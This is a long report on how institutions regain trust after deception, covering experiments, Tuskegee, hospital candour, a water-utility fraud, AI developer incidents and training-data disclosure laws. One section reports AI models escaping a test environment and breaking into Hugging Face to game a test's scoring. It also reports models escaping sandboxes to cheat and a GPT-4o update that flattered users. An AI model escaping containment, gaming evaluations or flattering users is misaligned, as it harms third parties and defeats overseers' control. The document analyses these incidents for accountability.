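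A promise raised passing in round 3 by 58 points among players who had not been deceived, but by only about 7 points among those who had already received false promises. The advantage among undeceived players faded, and by round 6 those who had received no promise had nearly caught up. The apology had no detectable effect on passing in either group.

Lying was profitable only at first. Averaged over the later messages, a lying partner would have earned $12.10 a round in rounds 1 and 2, compared with $8.53 for a partner who took the money without lying. In rounds 3 to 6, the liar would have earned $3.95 a round and the other partner $6.48, so three rounds of fair play were enough to wipe out the liar's early gain.

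Schweitzer and colleagues concluded that trust "never fully recovers" after deception, but the game can't establish that. The players saw only four fair rounds before the last decision, and the long-run figure is an extrapolation with a wide margin of error, roughly 4 to 70 points. The estimate of the gap in round 6 is much more precise. The lies raised passing in round 2 by 35 points, so more of the deceived players put money at risk and saw the partner take it. Some of the lasting gap may come from that loss rather than from the lie itself. The apology was also weak, expressing regret for "taking so much" without mentioning the lies, explaining them or offering any money back.

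### Telling people about reforms

Institutions seldom get the chance to win people back over repeated interactions. More often they announce that they have changed. Psychology is a good test of whether such announcements work, because the field has had its own scandal. In 2015 the Reproducibility Project repeated 100 published psychology experiments and reported that only a third to a half of the original findings held up. Many psychologists blamed habits such as repeating an experiment until it worked and publishing only the striking results. Few had meant to deceive anyone, so this case is milder than tobacco or Tuskegee, and trust should be easier to repair.

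*No replication, no trust?* (Wingen, Berkessel and Englich, 2020) reports five online experiments with 1,451 people in total. In one, participants guessed how many of 100 psychology findings had held up when the studies were repeated. The average guess was 61, and those who guessed higher trusted psychologists more. In the next experiment, people who read that 39 findings had held up rated their trust at 4.63 out of 7, compared with 5.26 for those who read that 83 had.

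The remaining three experiments tried to repair the damage:

- Some participants read that psychologists now publish their data and materials and register their plans before a study begins. Their trust was 4.80, compared with 4.66 for those who read only about the low success rate.
- Others read an explanation. Trust was 4.80 if the text blamed hidden differences between experiments, 4.45 if it blamed bad research practices, and 4.76 if it gave no explanation.
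- In the last experiment, participants read that the reforms had worked and that a new (invented) project in 2018 had confirmed 83 findings out of 100. Their trust was 4.54, compared with 4.35 without this news.

None of the repair attempts that Wingen and colleagues tested raised trust by more than chance could explain. The only clear difference was between the two explanations. People were harsher when the fault lay in researchers' conduct than when it lay in the difficulty of the work, which fits the pattern from the tax interview. The experiments could have missed small effects. In the doctoral thesis that reprints them, Wingen calculates that groups of this size would reliably reveal a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, but the reform texts changed trust by only 0.1 to 0.2.

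Farid Anvari and Daniël Lakens published a similar test in 2018 with 1,129 people, most of them Europeans. Reading about the failed replications lowered trust in past research. Adding a passage about reforms did not help, and people who read it trusted future research less than a control group that read nothing about the problem. Mede and co-authors reviewed these experiments and called the negative effects "relatively persistent".

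All of these participants had read only a few paragraphs. Methner, Dahme and Menzel (2023), in *The "Replication Crisis" and trust in psychological science*, suspected that this was too little. They showed 390 people in Germany a seven-and-a-half-minute video on the replication crisis and its causes. Half of them saw a version three and a half minutes longer, which also explained how each reform addressed a particular cause and how journals, funders and employers had adopted the reforms. Trust in researchers was 5.2 out of 7 after the longer video and 5.0 after the shorter one, a small but statistically significant difference.

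The longer video raised trust in current research findings from 5.0 to 5.3 and lowered trust in findings from before the crisis from 4.4 to 3.7. People who understood the reforms had become more sceptical of the work that deserved it, which is closer to warranted trust than a general rise would have been. However, the video may have worked partly because it was longer and better made, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted beyond that day. Because the comparison group already knew about the crisis, the study shows that a good account of reform is better than bad news alone, but not that it returns trust to its old level.

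It isn't obvious that the short texts should have worked. An unreformed profession could also publish a paragraph saying it had reformed, so a reader who doubts it is being sensible. Wingen and colleagues advise researchers to keep raising the success rate and not to cover up failures, according to Matthew Warren of the British Psychological Society's Research Digest. The AI equivalent of the short text is a blog post announcing a new data policy. An account of what went wrong and how each change prevents a repetition would probably do somewhat better, and would give outsiders something specific to check.

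### Monitoring that the wrongdoer volunteers for

A company can also give other people the power to catch and punish it. Economists call this posting a hostage, because the company hands over something it will lose if it misbehaves. Kazuya Nakayachi and Motoki Watabe tested the idea in 2005 with stories about organisations that had lost public trust. People thought better of an organisation that chose to accept monitoring and penalties than of one that had them forced on it. Kurt Dirks and colleagues reported four experiments in 2011 on two responses to an offence: accepting a penalty for it and accepting controls on future conduct. Both helped to the extent that people took them as a sign of repentance. *A cognitive process model of trust repair* (2020) proposes that when a wrongdoer makes amends freely, victims judge the cause of the offence less likely to recur.

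An offer to pay a penalty for violations can be better evidence of honesty than a promise. Suppose that secretly training on excluded chats is worth $10 million a year to a developer, and that an annual inspection would catch it 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time. If the developer agrees to pay $50 million whenever the inspector reports a violation, it can expect to pay $40 million a year if it cheats and $2.5 million if it doesn't. An honest developer might well accept the $2.5 million to regain its customers, while a cheating one would refuse the terms or stop cheating. A denial is equally easy for both, so it doesn't help customers tell them apart.

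If a regulator imposes the same inspection on every developer, accepting it no longer sets a company apart. Good conduct also becomes weaker evidence of good character, since a dishonest company also behaves well when it expects an inspector. Schweitzer and colleagues cite experiments by Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan in which binding contracts held back the growth of trust, because people attributed their partner's cooperation to the contract. Compulsory inspection could therefore improve a company's conduct without doing much for its reputation. That may still be a good outcome for users. As long as the inspections continue, someone who wants her deleted chats kept out of the training data has little need to know whether the developer excludes them out of principle or fear.

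Outside the laboratory, a company may volunteer for monitoring because a law is coming, or choose a lenient inspector and a fine too small to affect it. Participants who read a short story about a firm accepting strict monitoring have no reason to suspect either.

### Two frameworks for organisations

Most of these experiments tested one response at a time, but an organisation after a scandal has to do many things at once. Nicole Gillespie and Graham Dietz set out four stages of trust repair in 2009: an immediate response, a diagnosis, reforms, and an evaluation of whether the reforms worked. Suppose a developer discovers that a broken filter has let excluded chats into its training data. It would first announce the fault, stop using the data and promise an inquiry. The diagnosis would have to explain why nobody noticed, and might find that engineers were under pressure to meet deadlines.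 The reforms would then address those causes, and the evaluation would test whether the new filter works.

Gillespie and Dietz thought that, to repair trust, an organisation must both limit its own misconduct and give positive signs of ability, goodwill and integrity. Limits alone would leave people thinking that the organisation behaves well only because it has to. They conceded, as Fuoli and colleagues note, that openness can reduce trust in the short run, but argued that a defensive response reduces it more later because it leaves people guessing about future conduct. A long case study of a utility company by Gillespie and others reached a similar conclusion.

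Reinhard Bachmann, Gillespie and Richard Priem (2015) sorted the research on repair into six mechanisms. The experiments support some of them better than others.

| Mechanism | How it should repair trust | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Sense-making | People reach a shared account of what happened and why | An account that blames bad conduct can lower trust |
| Relational repair | Apology, penance and compensation settle the grievance | Apologies suit mistakes better than dishonesty |
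| Regulation and controls | Rules, monitoring and penalties prevent a repetition | Probably more convincing when the wrongdoer volunteers |
| Ethical culture | Norms inside the organisation make misconduct unacceptable | Methner and colleagues included it among other reforms, so its own effect is unknown |
| Transparency | Outsiders can see what the organisation does | A brief notice of greater openness did little |
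| Transference | A third party that people already trust vouches for the organisation | None of these experiments isolated it |

Neither framework predicts how much trust a measure will restore or explains how to choose between measures that conflict, as they sometimes do. Markus Eberl and colleagues studied Siemens, the German engineering company, after its bribery scandal in the 2000s. Stricter rules reassured outsiders that the company was serious, but employees found the rules hard to apply and resented them.

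### From the laboratory to an institution

The participants in these experiments were mostly students or paid online volunteers, and the company or partner was usually fictitious. Only Schweitzer and colleagues put money at stake, and even they studied strangers over seven rounds. They suspected that a betrayal would hurt more in an established relationship, whereas Kim and colleagues expected their findings to hold for longer acquaintances. Kim's group also noted that organisations have responses that a job applicant lacks, such as dismissing the people responsible or creating an oversight committee. Because a company can replace its chief executive, it may regain trust after dishonesty somewhat more easily than an individual can.

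The general pattern seems likely to hold despite these differences. Students were less willing to hire a tax accountant who apologised for cheating than one who apologised for ignorance, and players recovered less trust in a partner who had lied than in one who had taken the same money without lying. Both are reasonable responses to the evidence participants had. The exact numbers deserve much less confidence. The advantage of denial probably shrinks as journalists and courts turn up more evidence, a process these experiments did not include.

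A larger difference is that players in the game could see how their partner behaved. Good conduct repaired trust because players learned after every round exactly what the partner had done, even if they no longer trusted the partner with any money. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that this made recovery easier than it often is in life, where people who feel cheated tend to leave and never find out whether the other side has improved. With an AI developer, even customers who stay do not find out. A user can see whether a chatbot's answers are helpful, so a year of good answers could restore her confidence in the developer's skill, but she could not tell from them whether the developer had kept her conversations out of the training data. For good conduct of that kind to regain her trust, somebody would have to show it to her.

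## Admitting a fault, explaining it and compensating for it

The companies in those experiments answered an accusation once, in a paragraph, whereas real institutions go on answering for years. DCU Business School adds amends and openness to the response, diagnosis and reforms that Gillespie and Dietz described. For an institution that has deceived people, these elements amount to five steps: an investigation with published findings, an explanation specific enough to check, an apology that accepts responsibility, compensation, and a change that outsiders can observe.

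The harder a step would be for an institution that was still lying, the more it should reassure people. An apology is easy, but a detailed explanation is riskier because a single document or former employee could contradict it. Compensation costs money, and a visible change has to stay in place while people watch.

### Tuskegee: payment in 1974, apology in 1997

The US government took these steps slowly and out of order. A panel of outside advisers investigated the Tuskegee syphilis study within months of the 1972 news story and called it ethically unjustified. Brandt, a historian who later studied the doctors' letters, complained that the panel had focused on the withheld penicillin and the lack of consent, and so had missed how thoroughly the doctors deceived the men. The public therefore had the official findings in 1973 but no full explanation until Brandt published one in 1978.

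The men then obtained compensation by suing. Under the $10 million settlement of 1974, each surviving man with syphilis received $37,500, and the heirs of each who had died received $15,000. Men in the comparison group and their heirs received less. The government did not apologise, but it promised the survivors medical care for life and paid for their burials, and it soon extended the care to wives and children who had been infected.

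President Clinton apologised for the Tuskegee syphilis study in May 1997, when eight of the men studied were still alive. He called the government's conduct "shameful" and promised money for a centre for bioethics at Tuskegee University. The officials responsible had left long before, so the admission did the government little harm, and the public learned nothing new from it about how the current health service behaved.

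The payments and medical care helped the families whether or not they trusted the government afterwards. There is little evidence that the apology changed wider trust. The Baltimore survey still found a racial gap in mistrust eight years later, but there is no matching survey from before 1997 to show whether the gap had narrowed. The survey also suggested that the mistrust has little to do with knowing about the study. If so, an apology for the study could not have reduced it much.

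### Hospitals that tell patients about their mistakes

Hospitals have a reason to keep quiet about a mistake that harms a patient, since an admission might become evidence in a lawsuit. In July 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting such mistakes. When a patient complained or a staff member reported an injury, risk managers with clinical experience investigated. If they found an error, the hospitals admitted fault and offered compensation. If they found none, the hospitals explained why to the patient and, when necessary, fought the claim. From 2002 the hospitals also used the findings to help prevent errors.

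A hospital's admissions of fault are informative because it sometimes refuses to make them. If it admitted fault to everyone who complained, a patient would learn nothing about her surgeon's conduct from an admission. She could also check a refusal, because she was still free to sue, obtain her records and hire an expert.

In *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation*, Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) examined 1,131 claims made between 1995 and 2007 and calculated monthly rates per 100,000 patient encounters (hospital discharges and outpatient visits).

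| | Before the programme | After full implementation in February 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| All new claims | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Claims that became lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Other claims | 4.90 | 3.77 |

The fall in lawsuits was almost certainly not due to chance, though the fall in claims that never became lawsuits could be. The average cost of a lawsuit fell from about $406,000 to $228,000, and the median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95. The counts include claims that began when the hospital told a patient about an error, so this openness did not bring the surge in claims that many doctors feared.

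It is less clear whether candour caused the fall. The study had no comparison hospitals, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in its later years. Richard Boothman, who ran the programme, co-wrote the study. It was also unusually easy for these hospitals to admit fault. They employed their own doctors, insured themselves and usually settled in the institution's name, which kept most individual doctors out of the national database of malpractice payments.

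Kachalia and colleagues did not measure trust, and the number of claims is a poor substitute for measuring it. Patients may decide not to sue because the hospital was honest with them or because the money was enough, and better care may mean that fewer patients are injured. A patient may also accept the money and never return to the hospital. The study is good evidence that a large institution can routinely admit its errors without going broke. This matters because institutions often stay silent for fear of the cost.

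### A water company that tried denial first

Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey chose Severn Trent Water, which supplies about four million British homes and businesses, as a case study in *Organizational reintegration and trust repair after an integrity violation* (2014) because it denied its first scandal and admitted its second. Its position resembled that of an AI developer because its regulator, Ofwat, relied partly on the company's own figures to decide how much it could charge, and lacked the staff and money to audit them. Some of those figures were false between 2000 and 2005.

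In May 2004 an employee reported that his bosses had told him to manipulate data on leaks and unpaid bills. The board publicly denied the allegation and asked the auditors who had just approved the company's accounts to investigate. The company also put the employee through a disciplinary hearing led by one of the managers he had accused. Senior managers repeatedly reworked the auditors' report, and the board sent Ofwat only an edited summary. The employee then took his evidence to the *Mail on Sunday*, which published it in November. Ofwat opened its own inquiry and later called in the Serious Fraud Office.

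A new board took over in early 2005. A year later it heard that the customer relations department had been distorting data too. This time the company agreed the terms of an investigation with Ofwat beforehand and promised to disclose the findings. The investigators interviewed thirty people over six months, and outside assessors checked their conclusions. The investigators found a document telling staff to hide their working manuals and bring out an official set whenever an inspector came. The company gave the document to Ofwat at once.

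In March 2006, after Ofwat published its interim findings on the leakage data, the company apologised "unreservedly" and offered households refunds of £2.40 each, about £10.6 million in all. Ofwat separately ordered it to cut bills by £42 million and in 2008 fined it £35.8 million. The company did not appeal. It pleaded guilty that summer, and the judge halved the criminal fine to £2 million, partly because the company had cooperated. It also compensated the employee whose report it had tried to suppress.

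The company's conduct seems to have improved. After missing its leakage targets for years, it met them consistently. Its rank for customer satisfaction rose from the bottom of the industry in 2005–06 to the top by 2008, and a panel of industry judges named it Utility of the Year in 2009. Gillespie and colleagues concluded that the denial had made the original breach worse and that openness helped the company recover. In the experiments, denial often did better than apology, but those experiments did not cover what happens when an employee later exposes the denial to the press.

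The case has weaknesses as evidence about trust. The researchers interviewed five senior managers, who had reasons to present the recovery as a success, and one union official, but they did not survey customers. Households can't switch water companies, so staying with the company isn't evidence that they trusted it. Some of the performance figures presumably came from the company's own reports to Ofwat, the kind of data it had falsified before. The new board also had less choice than the old one, since the fraud investigation was already under way when it embraced openness. Its apologies blamed "the previous regime", which was easier than saying that the company had lied.

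### How AI developers have explained their failures

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users. Users noticed over the weekend, and the company began withdrawing the update on Monday. It published a short account that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

In its longer account, OpenAI admitted that some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but that it released the update anyway because the other tests looked good and a small group of trial users liked it. OpenAI could easily have kept this to itself, but it disclosed the decision and called it "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared this account to a good engineering report on an outage, though he had found the first one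 thin.

Users still had to take OpenAI's word for the cause. The embarrassing detail about the testers makes its account more believable, although a company could confess to a misjudgement to hide a worse motive. OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each release, to let behaviour problems block a release, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Outsiders can easily observe only the announcements.

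xAI's explanation a few weeks later was much vaguer. On 14 May 2025 somebody changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any conversation, of the Grok chatbot on the social network X. Grok began raising a contentious claim about South African politics in unrelated conversations. Users noticed almost immediately, and about a day later xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had bypassed its review process. VentureBeat, in *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, pointed out that the company had not named the person responsible, described exactly what had changed or explained how it got past review.

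xAI had made a similar excuse before. In February, an xAI co-founder blamed a rogue employee when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, Engadget reported in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Whatever xAI changed after February did not prevent the same kind of failure in May.

The company did, however, begin publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and outsiders soon used them to check its claims. In July, after Grok had posted antisemitic remarks, xAI blamed a sentence in the system prompt. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that this sentence appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts, and criticised xAI for relying on employees to update them by hand. Because the prompts were public, anyone could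 see that xAI had kept its promise carelessly. By November 2025 the collection covered several versions of Grok, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Even with a complete collection, readers would have to trust that xAI runs the prompts it publishes, and they would learn nothing about how the company trained the model.

The most serious of these incidents led to the most detailed account. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face caught the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data were affected. After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI traced the break-in to its own models, and it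 admitted responsibility on 21 July. That was five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, as The Record noted in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and ten days after the break-in began.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams had seen related behaviour in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI wrote in its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, that some of these signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the full technical report, released the same day, it wrote that they "could have".

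OpenAI published that report after a month of pressure. Its first post had given only an outline, and Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, recorded complaints from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and John Schulman, a co-founder. Forlini (2026) observed in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the full report still omitted the instructions researchers had given the models. OpenAI's report also had less technical evidence than Hugging Face's, which included lines of code.

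Unlike the other incidents, this one had outside investigators. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the models' actions and reasoning, relying heavily on AI tools. They found that the models already had the answers to a test and were mainly trying to learn how it was scored so that they could fool the scoring. Press reports had said that the models broke in to steal the answers.

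The terms of the review limit what it can confirm. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the researchers took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, although they stated that nothing removed was important to their conclusions except where noted. They examined the models' behaviour over about a week, but did not check OpenAI's own report, internal investigation or planned reforms.

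Those reforms are extensive on paper. Automated monitors must now read the reasoning of capable models whenever the models use tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also ran its current monitoring on records of the incident and concluded that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Testing the monitoring this way is the right approach, but OpenAI carried out the test itself.

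### Faults that nobody outside would notice

In all of these cases, outsiders could see that something was wrong. Users read the flattery and Grok's odd replies, and Hugging Face found the intruders. A developer that admits a visible fault gives people little evidence of what it would do if nobody else knew, as with most data practices. Reporting a problem it could have hidden is a better sign. For example, METR says Anthropic has disclosed cases in which its models escaped test environments to cheat on tasks, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation.

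Michigan's procedure would suit a mistake with users' data quite well. Suppose the developer's broken filter, which let excluded chats into its training data, affected 5 million users. The developer could write to them, since it knows which accounts opted out, and tell them which dates and models were affected. It could pay each of them $20, or $100 million in total, without waiting for a lawsuit. An outsider could then confirm that the chats were gone from the data. Removing what a finished model had already learned from them would be harder and might require retraining the model.

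xAI offered no compensation in its statement about Grok, and neither did OpenAI in its posts about the flattery and the break-in. It isn't clear what OpenAI would owe someone its chatbot had flattered for a weekend, but the cost of cleaning up Hugging Face's servers should be easier to calculate. Anthropic paid authors for copying their books to settle a lawsuit.

AI developers have less incentive to be candid than the Michigan hospitals did. An injured patient often knows that something has gone wrong and can sue, so a hospital that stays silent risks an expensive trial. A user whose chats were accidentally included in training data would not know, so the developer could stay silent without consequence unless an employee talked or an inspector checked. Even an honest developer may be unable to reconstruct what happened if it has thrown away the records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*,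 a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends that developers keep activity logs, documentation of the AI system and details of the tools it could use, to help investigators establish the cause. Developers could also record which datasets went into each model and which filters they ran on them.

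## Publishing information, and the laws on disclosing training data

Records of which datasets went into a model help the public only if someone outside the company learns what they contain. The easiest way to inform outsiders is for the developer to publish a summary, which the European Union and California now require. Lawmakers usually hope that disclosure will increase trust and improve conduct, because people behave better when watched. Research on vaccines and on doctors' finances suggests that disclosure often does neither in the way its supporters expect.

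### Bad news about a vaccine

During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities had to decide how frank to be about the vaccines' drawbacks. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested different messages on more than 13,000 people, about half of them American and half Danish. Some participants read vague reassurance, and others read specific information that was either favourable or unfavourable to the vaccine.

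People who read frank bad news about the vaccine were less willing to take it, but they trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered their trust and made them more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Michael Bang Petersen explains that vagueness leaves people feeling that somebody may be misleading them. When people hesitate because of a known side effect, a doctor can discuss it with them.

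Trusting the franker authority is sensible, since one with something to hide would rather not volunteer a drawback.

Disclosing uncertainty also protects trust when conflicting information appears later. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) showed people an official announcement about a vaccine's effectiveness, worded either with certainty or with the uncertainties included, and then gave them conflicting information. Those who had read the certain version lost 0.34 standard deviations more trust, and their intention to get vaccinated also fell by 0.34 more. The true difference could plausibly be from 0.12 to 0.56. The estimate is still larger than the 0.1 to 0.2 by which short texts about reform changed trust in psychologists.

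Other research on vaccine messages mostly supports this. In a British trial in April 2021, summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, readers in general trusted balanced versions of persuasive messages no less than the originals, and people with neutral or negative views of the vaccine trusted them slightly more. But admitting uncertainty helps people only when the evidence justifies it. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes a study of a 2025 change to the CDC's vaccine messages, and reports that even small changes in official wording can greatly affect trust and behaviour.

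The vaccine results seem to conflict with the psychology experiments, in which news of failed replications lowered trust and accounts of reform barely restored it. The difference is probably who was at fault. A health authority gets credit for reporting a vaccine's side effects because they aren't its fault, whereas a failed replication reflects on the psychologists themselves. AI developers publish both kinds of news. A developer that admits its model often gets drug doses wrong may gain trust for its honesty, even while people use the model less. One that admits it copied pirated books will probably lose trust, and will deserve to lose it.

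### The register of payments to doctors

American drug companies have long paid doctors for talks and advice, and bought them meals. The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 made drug and medical device companies report these payments, and on 30 September 2014 the government began publishing them on the Open Payments website. Supporters expected patients to become better informed, doctors to turn down dubious money, and trust in medicine to grow.

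Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont already published such payments, so their residents could serve as a comparison group. In *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) surveyed a national panel around the time of the first release and again two years later. They analysed the answers of 1,388 people who had kept the same doctor throughout, and scored trust from 5 to 25 by adding up each person's ratings of five statements, such as "My doctor is extremely thorough and careful".

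Trust in people's own doctors fell by 0.56 points elsewhere relative to the three states, from an average of 20.5. Trust in the medical profession fell by 0.35 points, from 15.3. Patients trusted their own doctors less whether or not they knew that those doctors had taken money, so some honest doctors probably lost trust because of what others had done.

A fall of 0.56 is less than 3% of the scale's 20-point range. Only 144 participants lived in the comparison states, and there were only three such states, so an unrelated local change could distort the result. When Kanter and colleagues compared only north-eastern states, the fall was 0.44 and might have been due to chance. But the study may understate the effect, since it left out patients who changed doctors, and national press coverage also reached the comparison states.

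The fall in trust had a rational basis, because a patient who learns that payments are common but knows nothing about her own doctor has a reason to trust him slightly less. If she looked him up and found no payments, she ought to trust him more than before. But fewer than 5% of American adults knew about their doctors' payments or had used the website, according to earlier surveys that Kanter and colleagues cite. Young, Xie and Schmidt (2017), in *Towards Patient-Centered Conflicts of Interest Policy*, also found very low awareness and use. Nearly everyone learned that payments were common without finding out whether their own doctor received any.

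Doctors' conduct did change somewhat. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* compared surgeons before and after the register began. The earlier group were orthopaedic surgeons whose payments had become public under a 2007 legal settlement. Surgeons received more payments after the law, mostly food and drink, but the median value fell. Research payments did not change measurably. Smaller payments may mean less influence, although Congress did not intend surgeons to receive more of them. The study also lacked good data from before the law.

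### When disclosure makes advice worse

Having to reveal a conflict of interest may lead an adviser to give worse advice. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Each got advice from another volunteer who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high, and in one version the guesser learned of this incentive. Advisers whose incentive was disclosed recommended higher values than those whose incentive stayed secret. The guessers who knew of the incentive discounted the advice, but not by enough, and ended up worse off than those who didn't know.

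A 2026 review, *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, gives two reasons why disclosing a financial interest can make advice more biased. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say. They may also feel that being honest about the money has earned them the right to push their own interest. The effect may be smaller outside the laboratory, where many other things, such as professional rules and reputation, also influence advice.

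Disclosing conflicts of interest does not eliminate them. *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?*, a 2012 editorial in *PLoS Medicine*, reported that nearly 70% of the task force revising the American psychiatric diagnostic manual had financial ties to drug companies, up from 57% for the previous edition, despite a new policy on such conflicts.

AI developers disclose conflicts of this kind mainly in their terms of service. A company that writes "we may use your conversations to improve our models" might feel free to collect more of them because it has warned users. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens, but the notice would probably do little to restrain the company if few users read it.

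### Information that its audience can assess

Onora O'Neill has long argued that publishing more information does not by itself help people decide whom to trust. The people it is meant for must be able to find it, understand it and have some way of judging whether it is true. The payments register met the last condition fairly well, since drug companies rather than doctors supplied the figures, but it failed the first because so few patients knew it existed.

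Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, apply similar reasoning to AI companies. They want each report to serve a particular group of readers and a decision those readers face. Investors deciding where to put their money need different facts from researchers looking for safety problems. They write mostly about investors. Accuracy is one of their standards, but they don't explain how a reader could check a report's accuracy.

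At least three groups want to know different things about training data. A novelist wants to know whether a developer copied her book. Someone who has discussed an illness with a chatbot wants to know whether that conversation was used to train a model. Researchers want to know whether the training data included the questions in a benchmark, a standard test of AI models, because a model that has seen the answers will get an inflated score. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), several researchers and organisations told a court that keeping training data undisclosed can hide such contamination, as well as personal information and illegal material.

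### What California and the European Union require

California enacted AB 2013, the Generative Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act, in September 2024. It applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system (one that produces text, images or similar material) and offers it to Californians, free or paid. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post a summary of the training data on their websites before releasing such a system or a major update. The requirement also covers systems released since 1 January 2022. Small companies and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are not exempt, but systems used only for security, flying aircraft or national defence are.

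California Civil Code's *Civil Code section 3111* lists twelve things that the summary must cover:

- **Origin:** the datasets' sources or owners, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.
- **Content:** the types of data, the number of data points (a range will do), and how the data serve the system's purpose.
- **Rights and privacy:** whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, personal information, or aggregate information about consumers.
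- **Handling:** any cleaning or processing and its purpose, the period of collection, the dates of first use, and whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated.

An earlier draft of the law would have required a description of each dataset, but lawmakers later changed this to "a high-level summary", according to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup. The law does not define "high-level", according to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). Ervin Cohen & Jessup argues that a single summary covering all datasets may fall short of the law's purpose, since a list of sources need not show which company supplied which dataset.

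The law has no penalties of its own. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the state to rely on its Unfair Competition Law, which allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation. The total would depend on what a court counted as one violation. The state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the rule, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

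The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The European Commission issued a standard form for these summaries in July 2025, which makes them easier to compare with each other than California's.

| | California's AB 2013 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026, for systems released since 2022 | 2 August 2025 for new models, 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
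| Websites | Sources or owners of datasets, with no set level of detail | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content collected, or fewer for small companies |
| Users' data | Whether the datasets include personal information | Whether the developer used conversations with its models or data from its other services |
| Enforcement | Probably the state, under general consumer law | The Commission, since 2 August 2026 |
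| Maximum fine | $2,500 per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| List of individual works | Not required | Not required |

A large developer could easily ignore a few fines of $2,500, but an EU fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion for a developer with a turnover of $50 billion. The EU fine is for a missing or inadequate summary, though, and neither law requires an outsider to compare a summary with the data. The EU also does not plan to check developers' training data work by work for copyright infringement.

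### What a novelist and a patient can learn from OpenAI's summary

OpenAI's summary for California groups the data for all of its systems into broad sources. It lists publicly available internet material, data from partners and licensed datasets, information from users and from the people who train its models, and synthetic data. OpenAI says it began collecting data around 2018.

Suppose a novelist thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI trained a model on her book. OpenAI's summary lists public web material and licensed data as sources, but the company would have published the same list whether or not it used her book, so the chance is still 50%. A closing date for data collection would let her rule out the book if she published it afterwards, but the summary gives only a start date of 2018, which rules out almost nothing because a developer can collect an old book at any time. The summary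 also doesn't separate the systems, so she can't tell which model might have been trained on her book.

She would learn more from the EU form in some cases. If a pirate library that hosts her book appeared among the most-used domains, her estimate should rise sharply. If her small website did not appear, she would learn little, because it might well be among the other 90% of domains, which are not listed.

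A man who has told ChatGPT about his epilepsy learns one useful fact from the summary, that OpenAI trains on information from users. That might prompt him to change his settings or keep medical details out of his conversations. He can't learn whether a particular conversation was used to train a model, whether staff removed his name first, or whether the company respected his choice if he had already opted out. The summary also doesn't settle whether he properly consented to any of this.

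The summary therefore gives people a general warning but no information about their own case. Patients who heard the news about drug company payments but never looked up their doctors were in a similar position. The register at least had an entry for each doctor, whereas neither AI law provides an entry that a novelist could look up.

### Compliance so far

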